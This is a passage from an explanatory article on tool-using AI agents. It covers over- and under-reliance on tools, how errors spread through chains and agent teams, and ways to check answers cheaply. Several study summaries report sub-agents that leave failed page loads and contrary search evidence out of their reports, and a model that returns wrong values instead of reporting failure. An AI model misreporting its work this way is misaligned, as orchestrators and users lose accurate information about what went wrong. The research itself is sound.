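The paired tasks in AgentAbstain avoid this problem because an agent gets credit only if it handles both halves of a pair correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The two best models were nearly tied, with 59.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini completed more of the tasks it should have carried out (about 90 percent, against about 76 percent for Opus) but stopped less often when it should have (65 percent, against about 79 percent).

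A similar test of trust in tools would include each question twice, once with a correct tool result and once with a wrong one. It would also need evidence that distinguishes the two results, such as a date, a second source or an impossible value. Without such evidence, even an ideal agent could not tell them apart, and the test would measure only the agent's general tendency to defer. That tendency was strong in the small models that Varlamov and colleagues tested.

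### Do agents trust tools too much or too little?

Xu and colleagues found that models prefer their own reasoning, while most of the earlier experiments found that models defer. This is partly because the experiments tested different models. Xu and colleagues studied open models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained specifically for maths with code. When the same model was tested for both deference and resistance, the results were consistent. GPT-5.4-mini deferred in both tests. It ignored the tool's value in only 5.5 percent of Soni's tasks and adopted 72 percent of the plausible wrong search results in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

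The tasks differ too. A model working through a long competition problem often has its own full derivation to compare with the program's output, and it has reason to doubt the program. In the one-step calculations that Yang and colleagues used, the program was simple and the model had less reason to doubt it. When given correct results, six models answered 99.8 percent of those problems correctly, so they almost never wrongly rejected a result.

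Instructions also differ in how much they encourage an agent to trust a tool. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the prompt for the two SimpleTIR models includes the words "you can choose to believe or not believe" the program's output. This can't explain the whole finding, because at least two of the four models in the "Tool Ignored" count had other prompts.

Training can change how closely a model's answers follow its tools' output. Hwang and colleagues compared models that had been trained by different methods to use Python for maths, and checked how often each model's final answer appeared in the output of its own code. The share was 99.2 percent for their model, 88.4 percent for ReTool, 74.3 percent for rStar2-Agent and lower for several others. The measure is imperfect because it also counts cases where a model works out the answer in words and runs code only to confirm it.

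The remaining difference comes from which answers the researchers counted. Xu and colleagues report the share of wrong answers that came from ignoring a correct tool, and that share can be large even for an agent that nearly always defers. Suppose an agent solves 1,000 problems with a tool that is right on 900 of them. The agent ignores 2 percent of the correct results and adopts 80 percent of the wrong ones. If every ignored correct result leads to a wrong answer, and every rejected wrong result to a right one, the agent makes 18 errors by ignoring the tool and 80 by trusting it. Ignoring the tool accounts for 18 percent of its errors, above the 15 percent minimum that Xu and colleagues found, even though the agent defers far too much.

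If the tool improves until it is right on 990 of the 1,000 problems and the agent behaves as before, the agent makes about 20 errors by ignoring the tool and eight by trusting it. Most of its mistakes now come from underreliance, so a developer needs to know how often the tool is wrong before deciding whether to make the agent more or less sceptical.

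## How does one wrong output spread through later steps?

Most tests of adoption check whether an agent uses one tool output in one answer. In a longer task, the agent uses each output to calculate the next value, write the next query or choose the next tool, so a single error can affect every later step. Two simple models help explain this. One tracks the size of an error, and the other tracks the probability that the agent's work contains one.

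### How large does the error become?

Suppose the workshop with two products keeps its accounts in a database, and a tool reports last month's income as €1,010 instead of €1,000. That is an error of 1 percent. The agent subtracts €950 in costs and gets a profit of €60 instead of €50, which is 20 percent too high. The error is still €10, but it is now part of a much smaller number. If $a$ is the true value, $\delta$ is its relative error and the agent subtracts an exact number $b$, the new relative error is

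$$\delta' = \delta\cdot\frac{a}{a-b} = 1\%\cdot\frac{1000}{50} = 20\%$$

The closer the two numbers are, the more the subtraction magnifies the error. Other operations magnify it less. Multiplying the profit by 12 to get a yearly figure leaves the error at 20 percent, and squaring a number roughly doubles a small relative error. Averaging shrinks the error. If one of ten equal monthly figures is 1 percent too high, the average is only 0.1 percent too high.

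Rounding can remove an error. If the agent rounds income to the nearest hundred before it subtracts, €1,010 becomes €1,000 and the profit comes out right. But rounding can also turn a €2 error into a €100 error, because €1,049 becomes €1,000 while €1,051 becomes €1,100.

Thresholds have a similar effect. In the Lisbon example, if the owner plans to buy a machine once the monthly profit reaches €55, the false €60 triggers the purchase. The size of the original €10 error then hardly matters, because the agent goes on to arrange delivery and payment for a machine the owner shouldn't have bought.

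This model assumes that the later steps are correct and that the agent never goes back to check the income.

### How likely is the work to contain an error?

The second model ignores size and treats the agent's work as either correct or wrong. At each step, correct work goes wrong with probability $e$, and the agent repairs wrong work with probability $r$. If $w(t)$ is the probability that the work is wrong after $t$ steps, then

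$$w(t+1) = w(t)(1-r) + (1-w(t))\,e$$

The first term is wrong work that stays wrong, and the second is correct work that goes wrong. If the agent starts with correct work, the solution is

$$w(t) = \frac{e}{e+r}\left(1-(1-e-r)^t\right)$$

With any repair at all, the probability settles at $e/(e+r)$, where new errors and repairs balance.

If an agent has a fresh error rate of 2 percent per step and never repairs its errors, the chance that its work is wrong after 50 steps is $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64 percent. If it repairs a fifth of its errors at each step, the chance levels off at 9 percent and has almost reached that level after ten steps. Repair helps more here than halving the fresh error rate to 1 percent, which without repair still leaves a 39 percent chance of being wrong after 50 steps.

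The model assumes that both rates stay constant throughout the task, that one repair fixes everything, and that an old error is as easy to repair as a new one. Its most doubtful assumption is that all kinds of error are equally easy to repair. In the ToolMaze test, for example, agents recovered from error messages far more often than from plausible wrong values.

Suppose half of the fresh errors are obvious and the agent repairs them at a rate of 40 percent per step, but it never repairs the other half. The average repair rate is still 20 percent, but the chance of being wrong after 50 steps is about 40 percent instead of 9 percent. A developer who measures only the average would greatly overestimate the agent's reliability.

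### A theorem about linear growth

In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about a third quantity, the total distortion over a chain of tool calls. They score each response's distortion $\Delta_t$ between 0 and 1, based on which expected facts are missing or wrong and how far the response's meaning is from the reference. The total after $T$ calls is $D(T)=\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_T$.

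The theorem limits how far this total can rise above its expected value. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the excess is smaller than

$$\sqrt{2T(1+C)^2\ln(1/\eta)}, \qquad C=\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta B}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of a response's influence that survives each step, $B$ is the number of later queries that a response directly affects, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how strongly a changed response alters later ones. The theorem assumes that $\beta B<1$, so that influence fades, and that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the responses.

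The proof tracks the expected final total, updated after each response. Because influence fades, one response can change this expectation by at most $1+C$. Azuma's inequality then limits how far these changes can add up in one direction. The margin grows with the square root of the number of calls, so a chain four times as long has a margin only twice as wide.

Fan and colleagues cap each response's error score at 1, so ten responses can't total more than 10, however badly the agent does. They conclude that errors grow at most linearly and cannot explode, but that limit follows from the scale they chose. A profit estimate that is 20 percent too high could get the same score as one that is 2,000 percent too high. The total would also rise linearly if the agent made a new, unrelated error at every step and none of them spread.

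The margin is wide. With $\beta=0.7$, $B=1$ and $\alpha=1$, the 95 percent margin for ten calls is about 34, although the total can't exceed 10. With these values, the formula gives a tighter limit than the number of calls only when the chain is longer than 112 calls.

In the experiments, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters used tools that always returned the same stored data. Total distortion rose by about 0.5 per call in chains of 10 to 60 calls. Raising $\beta$ from 0.7 to 0.9, which made queries depend more on earlier responses, increased the rate by only about 4 percent. Most of the distortion therefore seems to have arisen at each step rather than carried over from earlier ones. The researchers report that giving more weight to similarity of meaning cut distortion by 80 percent, but this changed only how they scored the responses.

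The paper advises agents to "re-ground" about every nine steps, which means going back to an authoritative source. The number comes from asking when an error's influence, $\beta^k$ after $k$ steps, falls below 5 percent:

$$k = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.7} \approx 8.4$$

The researchers set the 0.7 in their program for generating queries. Their estimates from the results, 0.68 to 0.71, are close to that setting but don't show how quickly errors fade in other agents.

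The formula is also an odd basis for a schedule, because the agent would check less often when errors last longer. If influence fades more slowly, with $\beta=0.9$, the recommended interval is 29 steps. In the model, an error has almost faded away by the time a check is due. But a wrong income figure in the workshop's accounts would stay wrong until someone corrected it, so an early check would prevent more damage than a late one.

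### How much do an agent's earlier errors cost it?

Agents often do worse late in a task. Errors spreading from earlier steps can cause this, but so can the growing length of the record of those steps. Researchers can separate the two effects with two tests. In a teacher-forced test, the model gets a correct record of all earlier steps and makes only the next call. In a free-running test, it continues from its own earlier calls, including any mistakes. The difference between the two scores measures how much the model's earlier errors lower its score.

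Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, ran both tests on chains of up to eight calls. Each tool turned one number into another using a formula that the model couldn't see. The model then had to choose the next tool based on whether the result was odd or even. A wrong choice produced a wrong number, which could lead to another wrong choice. The tools worked correctly, so the first error was always the model's, but a wrong number from a faulty tool would enter the chain in the same way.

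The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, were:

| Calls in the task | Correct with a correct history (%) | Correct with its own history (%) | Share of accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 69.2 | 59.2 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| 6 | 57.2 | 17.9 | 68.6 |
| 8 | 54.3 | 17.4 | 68.0 |

The second column falls slowly as the record gets longer, while the third falls much faster. In six-call tasks, the model lost 69 percent of the accuracy it had with a correct history, and ALLaM 2 7B, another small model, lost 68 percent.

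Larger models made far fewer errors. Qwen3.6-27B made none in 298 free-running steps. Llama 3.3 70B lost 19 percent of its accuracy in the six-call tasks, but there were only 12 such tasks, so the true figure could be from about 6 to 35 percent. The loss of more than two thirds therefore applies to weak models on a task they found hard.

The small model's results don't show whether it can recover from an error, because the scoring made recovery impossible. A call counted as correct only if it matched the one correct sequence, and after an error the model couldn't work out the numbers in that sequence because the formulas were hidden. None of the 869 calls made after an error counted as correct. The results do resemble the probability model without repair. A model that is right 57.2 percent of the time at each step and never recovers after its first error gets an average of 21 percent of six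 calls right, and the measured figure was 18 percent. But as Noorain and colleagues point out, a model that corrected a fifth of its errors would have produced the same data as one that corrected none.

The researchers then rescored the stored responses, counting a call as correct if it followed from the number the model actually had. By this measure, accuracy after an error was 15 percent lower than before it for Llama 3.1 8B (interval 2 to 27 percent) and 32 percent lower for ALLaM (7 to 50 percent). The intervals are wide, but most of the loss seems to have come from reasonable steps that started from a wrong number. A reviewer who checked only whether each step followed from the last would miss much of this loss.

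Short tasks can also make errors look less harmful than they are, because an error in the final step has no later step to affect. Llama 3.3 70B made seven errors in four-call tasks, six of them in the final step.

### What if two tools are wrong in the same task?

In the two-tool tasks from Yang and colleagues, agents retrieved a fact with a search engine or a sub-agent, then used it in a calculation with a code runner. When both tools were wrong, accuracy was 20 to 26 percent.

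Agents adopted between 49 and 63 percent of the wrong returns from each tool. If resisting one error has no effect on resisting the other, the chance of resisting both is the product of the two separate chances. For the two pairs of tools, that gives

$$(1-0.491)(1-0.550)\approx 23\%, \qquad (1-0.626)(1-0.527)\approx 18\%$$

These figures are close to the measured accuracy, so the damage was about what two separate chances of error would cause. The experiment doesn't show how far the first error would have spread alone, because the researchers also corrupted the code runner's output. With a working code runner, an agent that adopted the wrong fact would have calculated correctly with it, like the agent that multiplied the wrong Lisbon hotel price by five nights.

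### When a failure sends the agent off course

A bad tool output can also lead an agent away from any route to the answer. *PlanBench-XL* tests this with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the full list of tools and has to search for the ones it needs. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine calls, and there are often longer routes.

The researchers blocked some routes by replacing a necessary tool with one that gave an error message, returned a useless value or did a different job. They always left at least one route open. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9 percent of the tasks with nothing blocked, about 30 percent with one route left, and 11.4 percent when only the longest route was left.

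When the researchers introduced one kind of failure at a time, silent failures lowered accuracy the most for every model they compared. Some silent failures returned absurd values, such as a refund status of "tuna". Even so, GPT-5.4 used the returned value in a later call after 56 percent of silent failures, and Llama 3.3 70B did so after 76 percent. The test environment rejected calls containing values from unreliable tools, but a live system might accept them, and the error could then spread further.

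Agents didn't always change their plan after an error message. Some went on to search for tools that needed the information the failed call should have supplied.

The researchers also examined failed runs in which they had blocked nothing. In 72 percent of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, then made a call that didn't help, and never made progress again. Across four models, the agent returned to useful steps in only 3 percent of failures. This figure leaves out runs in which the agent recovered and solved the task, so it doesn't measure how often agents recover overall.

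In 78 percent of the cases where an agent made an unhelpful call, it had already found a tool that would have helped. Agents tended to pick tools from their latest searches and overlook useful ones they had found earlier. Telling agents to keep exploring after a wrong answer, up to five times per task, raised accuracy by less than five points for most models.

Models also failed in different ways. With some routes blocked, GPT-5.4 reported that it could not provide an answer in 81 percent of its failures, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong value in 66 percent of its failures. If these models worked as sub-agents, an orchestrator would usually receive an error report when GPT-5.4 failed, but would often receive a wrong answer when DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed.

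### What does a sub-agent leave out?

An orchestrator usually receives a sub-agent's report without the tool calls behind it. If a website fails to load and the sub-agent answers anyway without mentioning the error, the orchestrator has no sign that anything went wrong.

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents coped with failures like this. They gave four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions with several independent parts, such as the publication years of five books. In the first set-up, a single agent searched the web itself. In the second, an orchestrator without web access had to pass each part to a sub-agent. In the third, it could choose whether to do so. The orchestrator saw only the sub-agents' final answers.

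| Accuracy (%) | Single agent | Forced delegation | Optional delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from before the models' training cutoff | 77 | 77 | 74 |
| Newer facts | 75 | 66 | 64 |
| Items where a website refused a page visit | 73 | 54 | 52 |
| Items where a page had no readable text | 60 | 50 | 45 |

The single agent outscored the orchestrator and its sub-agents by about 20 points on items where a website had blocked access, roughly twice its lead on newer facts in general. A single agent can see which site blocked it and try another, while an orchestrator relies on its sub-agent to report the problem. In one case, a sub-agent couldn't open a page on the World Bank's website and didn't say so, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same problem.

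Hidden errors probably explain only part of the difference. Visits were refused on different items in each set-up, so some of those items may have been harder. Telling sub-agents to report failed visits also brought only limited gains.

Errors can also pass from the orchestrator to the sub-agent. When GPT-5 was asked when the 2026 book *The Night We Met* came out, it told its sub-agent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The sub-agent correctly gave the song's year, 2015, but this solved the wrong problem, as a solver does when a constraint is missing. The orchestrators often added details of this kind, and for recent books the details were mostly wrong. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified whether a recent title was a book, a film or something else, it was right only 6 percent of the time.

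A sub-agent can also see evidence against its answer and leave it out of its report. GPT-5, acting as the orchestrator, asked a sub-agent for the year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel. The novel appeared in the sub-agent's search results three times, but the sub-agent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator used that answer. A single agent would still have had the search results in its context when it wrote its answer.

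A sub-agent can report a file's contents accurately and still leave out the reason to doubt them. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) describes a test with planted false records. An orchestrator that read the file itself pointed out the missing source information in all 180 trials, while weaker sub-agents mentioned it in only 96 of their 180 reports.

Stojanovska and colleagues found that orchestrators openly challenged about 3 percent of the answers from sub-agents and sent out 7 to 9 percent of the tasks again. But some of the rejected answers were correct. One sub-agent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* was published in 2016, and the orchestrator rejected this because it had the date as 2022.

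### Does a longer chain make errors more contagious?

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out a chain of calculations in which each stage used the previous result. They introduced a fault near the start and counted how many later stages it corrupted, a measure they call the cascade radius.

When a tool call failed, the model did the calculation by hand, so the radius was zero at every chain length. For less visible faults, such as false information in the context, conflicting results from sub-agents and ambiguous instructions, the average radius rose from 0.93 in chains of three stages to 4.67 in chains of seven.

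This doesn't mean that errors became more contagious in longer chains. In a three-stage chain, only one stage came after the fault, and in a seven-stage chain there were five. As a share of the stages that could go wrong, the damage was almost constant:

| Stages in the chain | Stages after the fault | Average number corrupted | Share corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.93 | 93 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.85 | 93 |
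| 5 | 3 | 2.80 | 93 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.63 | 91 |
| 7 | 5 | 4.67 | 93 |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that part of this growth comes from their task design, in which every stage depends on the one before it. In an office workflow with some independent stages, an error would probably reach fewer stages.

Recovery depended on the type of fault. In a shorter version of the test, the model recovered from all failed tool calls, 30 percent of the ambiguous instructions and none of the other three faults. The pattern was similar for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. An average repair rate would hide these differences, as in the example with obvious and plausible errors. Repeating a step didn't help with the less visible faults, because the fault was still there the second time.

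The repair rate also depended on how the researchers described the task. When they presented the same calculation as a loan application passing through four office roles, recovery from failed tool calls fell from 100 to 70 percent.

Agents that read each other's messages can also spread an error in circles. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this with an equation much like the repair model above. The constant error rate $e$ becomes the chance of picking up a false claim from another agent:

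$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + (1-s_i(t))\Big[1-\prod_j\big(1-\beta s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ relies on the claim, $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it, and $\beta$ is the chance that an agent picks it up from one agent that relies on it. Neither $\delta$ nor $\beta$ has the same meaning as in the earlier formulas. The product covers every agent $j$ whose messages agent $i$ reads.

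While few agents rely on the claim, it tends to spread if $\beta\rho>\delta$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which an agent picks up the claim from one colleague, $\delta$ is the rate at which an agent drops it, and $\rho$ measures how densely the agents are connected. In a team of three where everyone reads everyone else's messages, $\rho$ is 2, so the claim tends to spread if $\delta$ is less than twice $\beta$. In a one-way chain, $\rho$ is zero, so the condition is never met, even though an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

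Xie and colleagues fitted the equation to experiments in which they planted a false claim. Agents picked up the claim from another agent with a probability of 37 to 92 percent per round, depending on how the team was connected, and dropped it with a probability of at most 2.5 percent. These are estimates for particular teams and planted claims. A tool that lets agents check the claim would presumably raise $\delta$.

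### Do teams of agents multiply errors by 17?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that teams of independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a central orchestrator amplify them by a factor of 4.4. The first figure does not mean that teams of independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

The "trace-level" factor estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents. It is calculated from the text in the agents' logs, with a single agent set at 1. A separate "task-level" factor, which compares a team's task failure rate with a single agent's, is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

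| Set-up | How the agents' work comes together | Trace-level factor | Extra text processed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | one agent does everything | 1.0 | 0 |
| Independent | software joins the results without comparing them | 17.2 | 58 |
| Decentralised | the agents debate | 7.8 | 263 |
| Hybrid | an orchestrator leads, and agents also talk to each other | 5.1 | 515 |
| Centralised | an orchestrator assigns the work and combines the results | 4.4 | 285 |

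The independent teams processed only 58 percent more text than a single agent, so the factor of 17.2 can't mean they did 17 times as much work in total. They completed 37.0 percent of their tasks on average, compared with 46.6 percent for single agents, so their failure rate was about 1.2 times as high (63.0 percent versus 53.4 percent).

The independent agents never read each other's work, so an error could not pass from one to another, but these teams had no step for comparing the results before joining them. An orchestrator can compare them, which may be why the centralised teams had a lower factor. However, the trace-level factor did not help predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency and the amount of communication.

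The type of task mattered far more. Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, team and test, with models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Centralised teams scored 81 percent higher than single agents on financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately. On a planning test set in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, centralised teams scored 50 percent lower than single agents, and independent teams scored 70 percent lower. The researchers did not inject any faults, and each team shared roughly the computing budget of a single agent. Some of the extra failures may therefore have happened because agents used up their budget, not because one agent's error reached another.

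## Can an answer be checked more cheaply than it was computed?

An agent that catches a tool's wrong answer immediately doesn't have to repair the later steps. The obvious check is to repeat the work with another tool, but that takes about as much effort as the first attempt, and the second tool may make the same mistake. Some answers take far less effort to check than to find, while others take more. Checks range from simple ones that rule out only absurd answers to strong ones that prove an answer is right.

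### Is the answer plausible?

Suppose an agent uses a calculator to multiply 4,817 by 263. The correct product is 1,266,871, but the agent doesn't know that. Both numbers are positive, so the product must be positive. It should be close to 5,000 × 260, or 1.3 million. Its last digit must be 1, because 7 × 3 = 21. If the numbers are a length and a width in metres, the answer must be in square metres.

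An answer of 126,687 fails the size and last-digit checks, but 1,268,671, which has two neighbouring digits swapped, passes all four checks.

A test with remainders catches this second error. Both 4,817 and 263 leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, so their product must leave a remainder of 1, as 10 × 10 does. The number with the swapped digits leaves 8. The same test with 9 would miss the error, because swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9. A wrong number picked at random would pass the test with 11 about one time in eleven.

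The agents that Yang and colleagues tested adopted about a quarter of the code results that were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101. Checking plausibility with a rough estimate would have helped, because it exposes most errors of that size. But an estimate can't reveal that a hotel price of €110 should be €140, since both are ordinary prices.

### Answers that come with a certificate

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates certificates with Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18. An agent can easily confirm that 18 divides both, but this doesn't prove that 18 is the largest number that does, since 6 also divides both.

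The extended version of the algorithm also returns two multipliers, here 4 and −5:

$$4\times 252-5\times 198=18$$

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. This proof holds no matter how the tool found the answer, even if it guessed.

*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out that when a tool returns certificates, its errors go unnoticed only if the checker misses them too. The checker can also have bugs, but it is usually much simpler than the tool and therefore easier to inspect. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* develops a method for proving checkers correct.

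### Is the plan the best one?

The workshop from the earlier example earns $3x+2y$ from $x$ batches of one product and $y$ of the other, and the solver's best plan is (3,1), with a profit of 11. The agent can substitute this plan into the three limits:

$$3+1\le 4,\qquad 3+3\times 1\le 6,\qquad 3\le 3$$

All three hold, so the plan is feasible, meaning the workshop can carry it out. But (0,2) also meets every limit and earns only 4, so substitution doesn't show that a plan is the best one.

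As in the earlier example, the proof adds up the limits. Doubling the machine limit, $x+y\le 4$, and adding the sales limit, $x\le 3$, gives $3x+2y\le 11$. Since (3,1) earns exactly 11, it is optimal. The certificate consists of the multipliers 2, 0 and 1 for the machine, material and sales limits. The material multiplier is zero because the proof doesn't use that limit.

The same method works for every linear programme. Let $c$ stand for the profits, let $Ax\le b$ be the limits, and let $x$ be a plan with no negative amounts. If the multipliers $u$ are not negative and $A^\top u\ge c$, then

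$$c^\top x\le u^\top Ax\le u^\top b$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound on profit. By the duality theorem of linear programming, whenever a best plan exists, some set of multipliers makes this bound equal to that plan's profit. Solvers usually find these multipliers while they look for the plan, so producing the certificate takes almost no extra computation. Checking it takes a few multiplications and additions for each limit.

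This is harder when the quantities must be whole numbers. Suppose every batch takes two hours, the workshop has three hours left, and it can't make part of a batch. With multipliers alone, the limit $2x+2y\le 3$ gives only $x+y\le 1.5$. Because $x+y$ must be a whole number, the certificate needs one more step to lower the bound to 1. Large problems can need a great many such steps, along with separate arguments for different cases.

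Even so, checking can be fast. An agent may rewrite an optimisation problem to make it easier to solve, and a mistake could change the answer. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, describe a checker for such rewrites. It takes the original problem, the new version and a certificate, and checks whether every feasible plan for either version can be converted into a feasible plan for the other that is at least as good. If so, both versions have the same best value.

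An AI agent rewrote 240 standard benchmark problems, the largest of which had 27.3 million non-zero coefficients. The checker accepted certificates for all 240, with a median time of 0.3 seconds, without solving any of the problems. It also rejected all 12,544 certificates that the researchers knew to be invalid. The times exclude writing the certificates. Bai and colleagues prepared the certificates after selecting the rewritten problems, so the perfect score doesn't show how often an agent's first attempt is correct.

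### Why is "no solution" harder to check?

A logic solver looks for a way to make each variable true or false so that every condition holds. Take three conditions on $a$ and $b$:

- $a$ or $b$
- not $a$, or $b$
- $a$, or not $b$

If the solver returns "both true", the agent can substitute the values and see that all three conditions hold. Adding a fourth condition, "not $a$, or not $b$", rules out every choice of values, so the solver has no example to return. The agent can still check this by trying all four combinations of the two variables, but 300 variables would have more than $10^{90}$ combinations, which is too many to try.

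The solver can instead return a proof log, a record of the steps that led to a contradiction. In this example, the first two conditions force $b$ to be true, whatever $a$ is, and the last two force it to be false. A checker can verify each step without repeating the search.

*The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) describes a widely used format for such logs. Each step adds or deletes a condition. A new condition must not turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one, and the checker can test this quickly. Deleting conditions that the proof no longer needs speeds up checking.

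Each step of a proof may be easy to check, but a proof can have billions of steps. *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (2019) settled a question about tiling seven-dimensional space with cubes by showing that a set of logical formulas had no solution. The proof logs took up 224 gigabytes and contained about 6.2 billion steps.

Optimality claims often combine an easy check with a hard one. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) studied small circuits that a program had designed to use as few logic gates as possible. Running a circuit again to confirm that it works takes microseconds. To show that no smaller circuit exists, the solver has to report "no solution" for a circuit with one gate fewer. Pandey had 121 of these "no solution" results, none of them previously checked. A simple counting argument settled ten, and proof logs confirmed the other 111.

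Checking the logs took 1.9 times as long as solving the problems, but it meant Pandey no longer had to trust the solver, a large program in which a hidden bug could produce a false "no solution". He also had to switch solvers because the checker rejected the default solver's logs, at least through the Python interface he used.

Proof logs can reveal solver errors. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025) built optimisation solvers into a larger program and tested it on 1,786 problems. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, wrongly labelled solutions as optimal nine times, across four of the problems. A version of the open solver SCIP designed to avoid rounding errors gave four wrong results.

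Writing the logs added about 11 percent to the typical solving time, but checking them took almost six times as long as solving. An agent could save every log and check it only when a mistake would be serious.

Many solvers still don't produce logs. The main tracks of the annual competition for SAT solvers, which handle problems like the one with $a$ and $b$, have required logs for several years, according to *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025). Logs are still uncommon among solvers for MaxSAT, a related problem in which the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible.

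### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

A check can be very reliable without proving the answer correct. Suppose a code runner multiplies two large square matrices, $A$ and $B$, and returns $C$. In Freivalds' test, the agent picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones, with one entry for each column. It multiplies $B$ by $r$, multiplies the result by $A$, and compares this with $C$ times $r$. If $C$ is correct, then $A(Br)=Cr$ for every $r$.

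Here is a small example with one wrong entry:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The 51 should be 50. With $r=(1,0)$, both sides equal (19, 43) and the test misses the error. With $r=(0,1)$, the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the test catches it. Of the four possible lists, the test catches the error with (0,1) and (1,1) and misses it with (0,0) and (1,0).

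Each trial misses any given error with probability at most 1/2. If $C$ has a wrong entry in some column, changing the matching entry of $r$ from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so they can't agree in both cases. The probability that twenty trials with fresh random lists all miss the error is at most $2^{-20}$, which is less than one in a million.

Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes $10{,}000^3$, or a trillion, multiplications. Each trial takes only 100 million, because multiplying by zeros and ones requires only additions. Twenty trials therefore take two billion multiplications, 1/500 as many as the ordinary method.

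The saving is smaller in theory, because faster ways to multiply matrices exist. The work grows as a power of the matrix size $n$, and the smallest achievable power is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. The best known upper limit on it was about 2.3713 until OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October 2026. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proved this result again in a more general form. In November, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

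OpenAI's paper also claims that any method needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, as Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). For $n=10{,}000$ that is 500 million. One trial of the test takes a fifth of this minimum, but twenty trials take four times the minimum. The advantage of an $n^2$ check over the best possible recalculation grows only as $n^{1/4}$, so it doubles when the matrices become 16 times as wide. The result doesn't change practical computing, where the test still takes much less computation than the multiplication methods that ordinary software uses.

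Rounding can make the two sides differ slightly even when $C$ is correct, so the agent has to allow a small difference. A small error in $C$ could then pass the test.

### Does a second tool help?

If an answer has no certificate, the agent can check it against a second tool's answer. Suppose each tool is wrong on 5 percent of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5 percent of 5 percent of questions, or 0.25 percent. If instead the second tool is wrong 60 percent of the time when the first is wrong, both are wrong on 3 percent of questions, twelve times as many.

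| Share of questions (%) | Independent errors | 60 percent of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools right | 90.25 | 93 |
| Only one tool right | 9.5 | 4 |
| Both tools wrong | 0.25 | 3 |

If the tools also give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, an answer they agree on has a 3.1 percent chance of being wrong, only a little better than the 5 percent for a single tool. If their errors were independent, the chance would be below 0.3 percent.

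Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Knight and Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, and the researchers ran each program on a million random test cases.

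Twenty-three of the programs were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their errors had been independent. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, several students tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

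Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may help less than the theory of independent errors predicts, not that it is useless. They also cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of the method replied that better development practices would keep failures independent.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Various agents and models wrote programs in different languages from the same specification, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were independent.

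Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), that circle has radius 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them.

Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of all the failures came from a single bad program, which the other two could outvote. Voting did much less to prevent failures from shared mistakes, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

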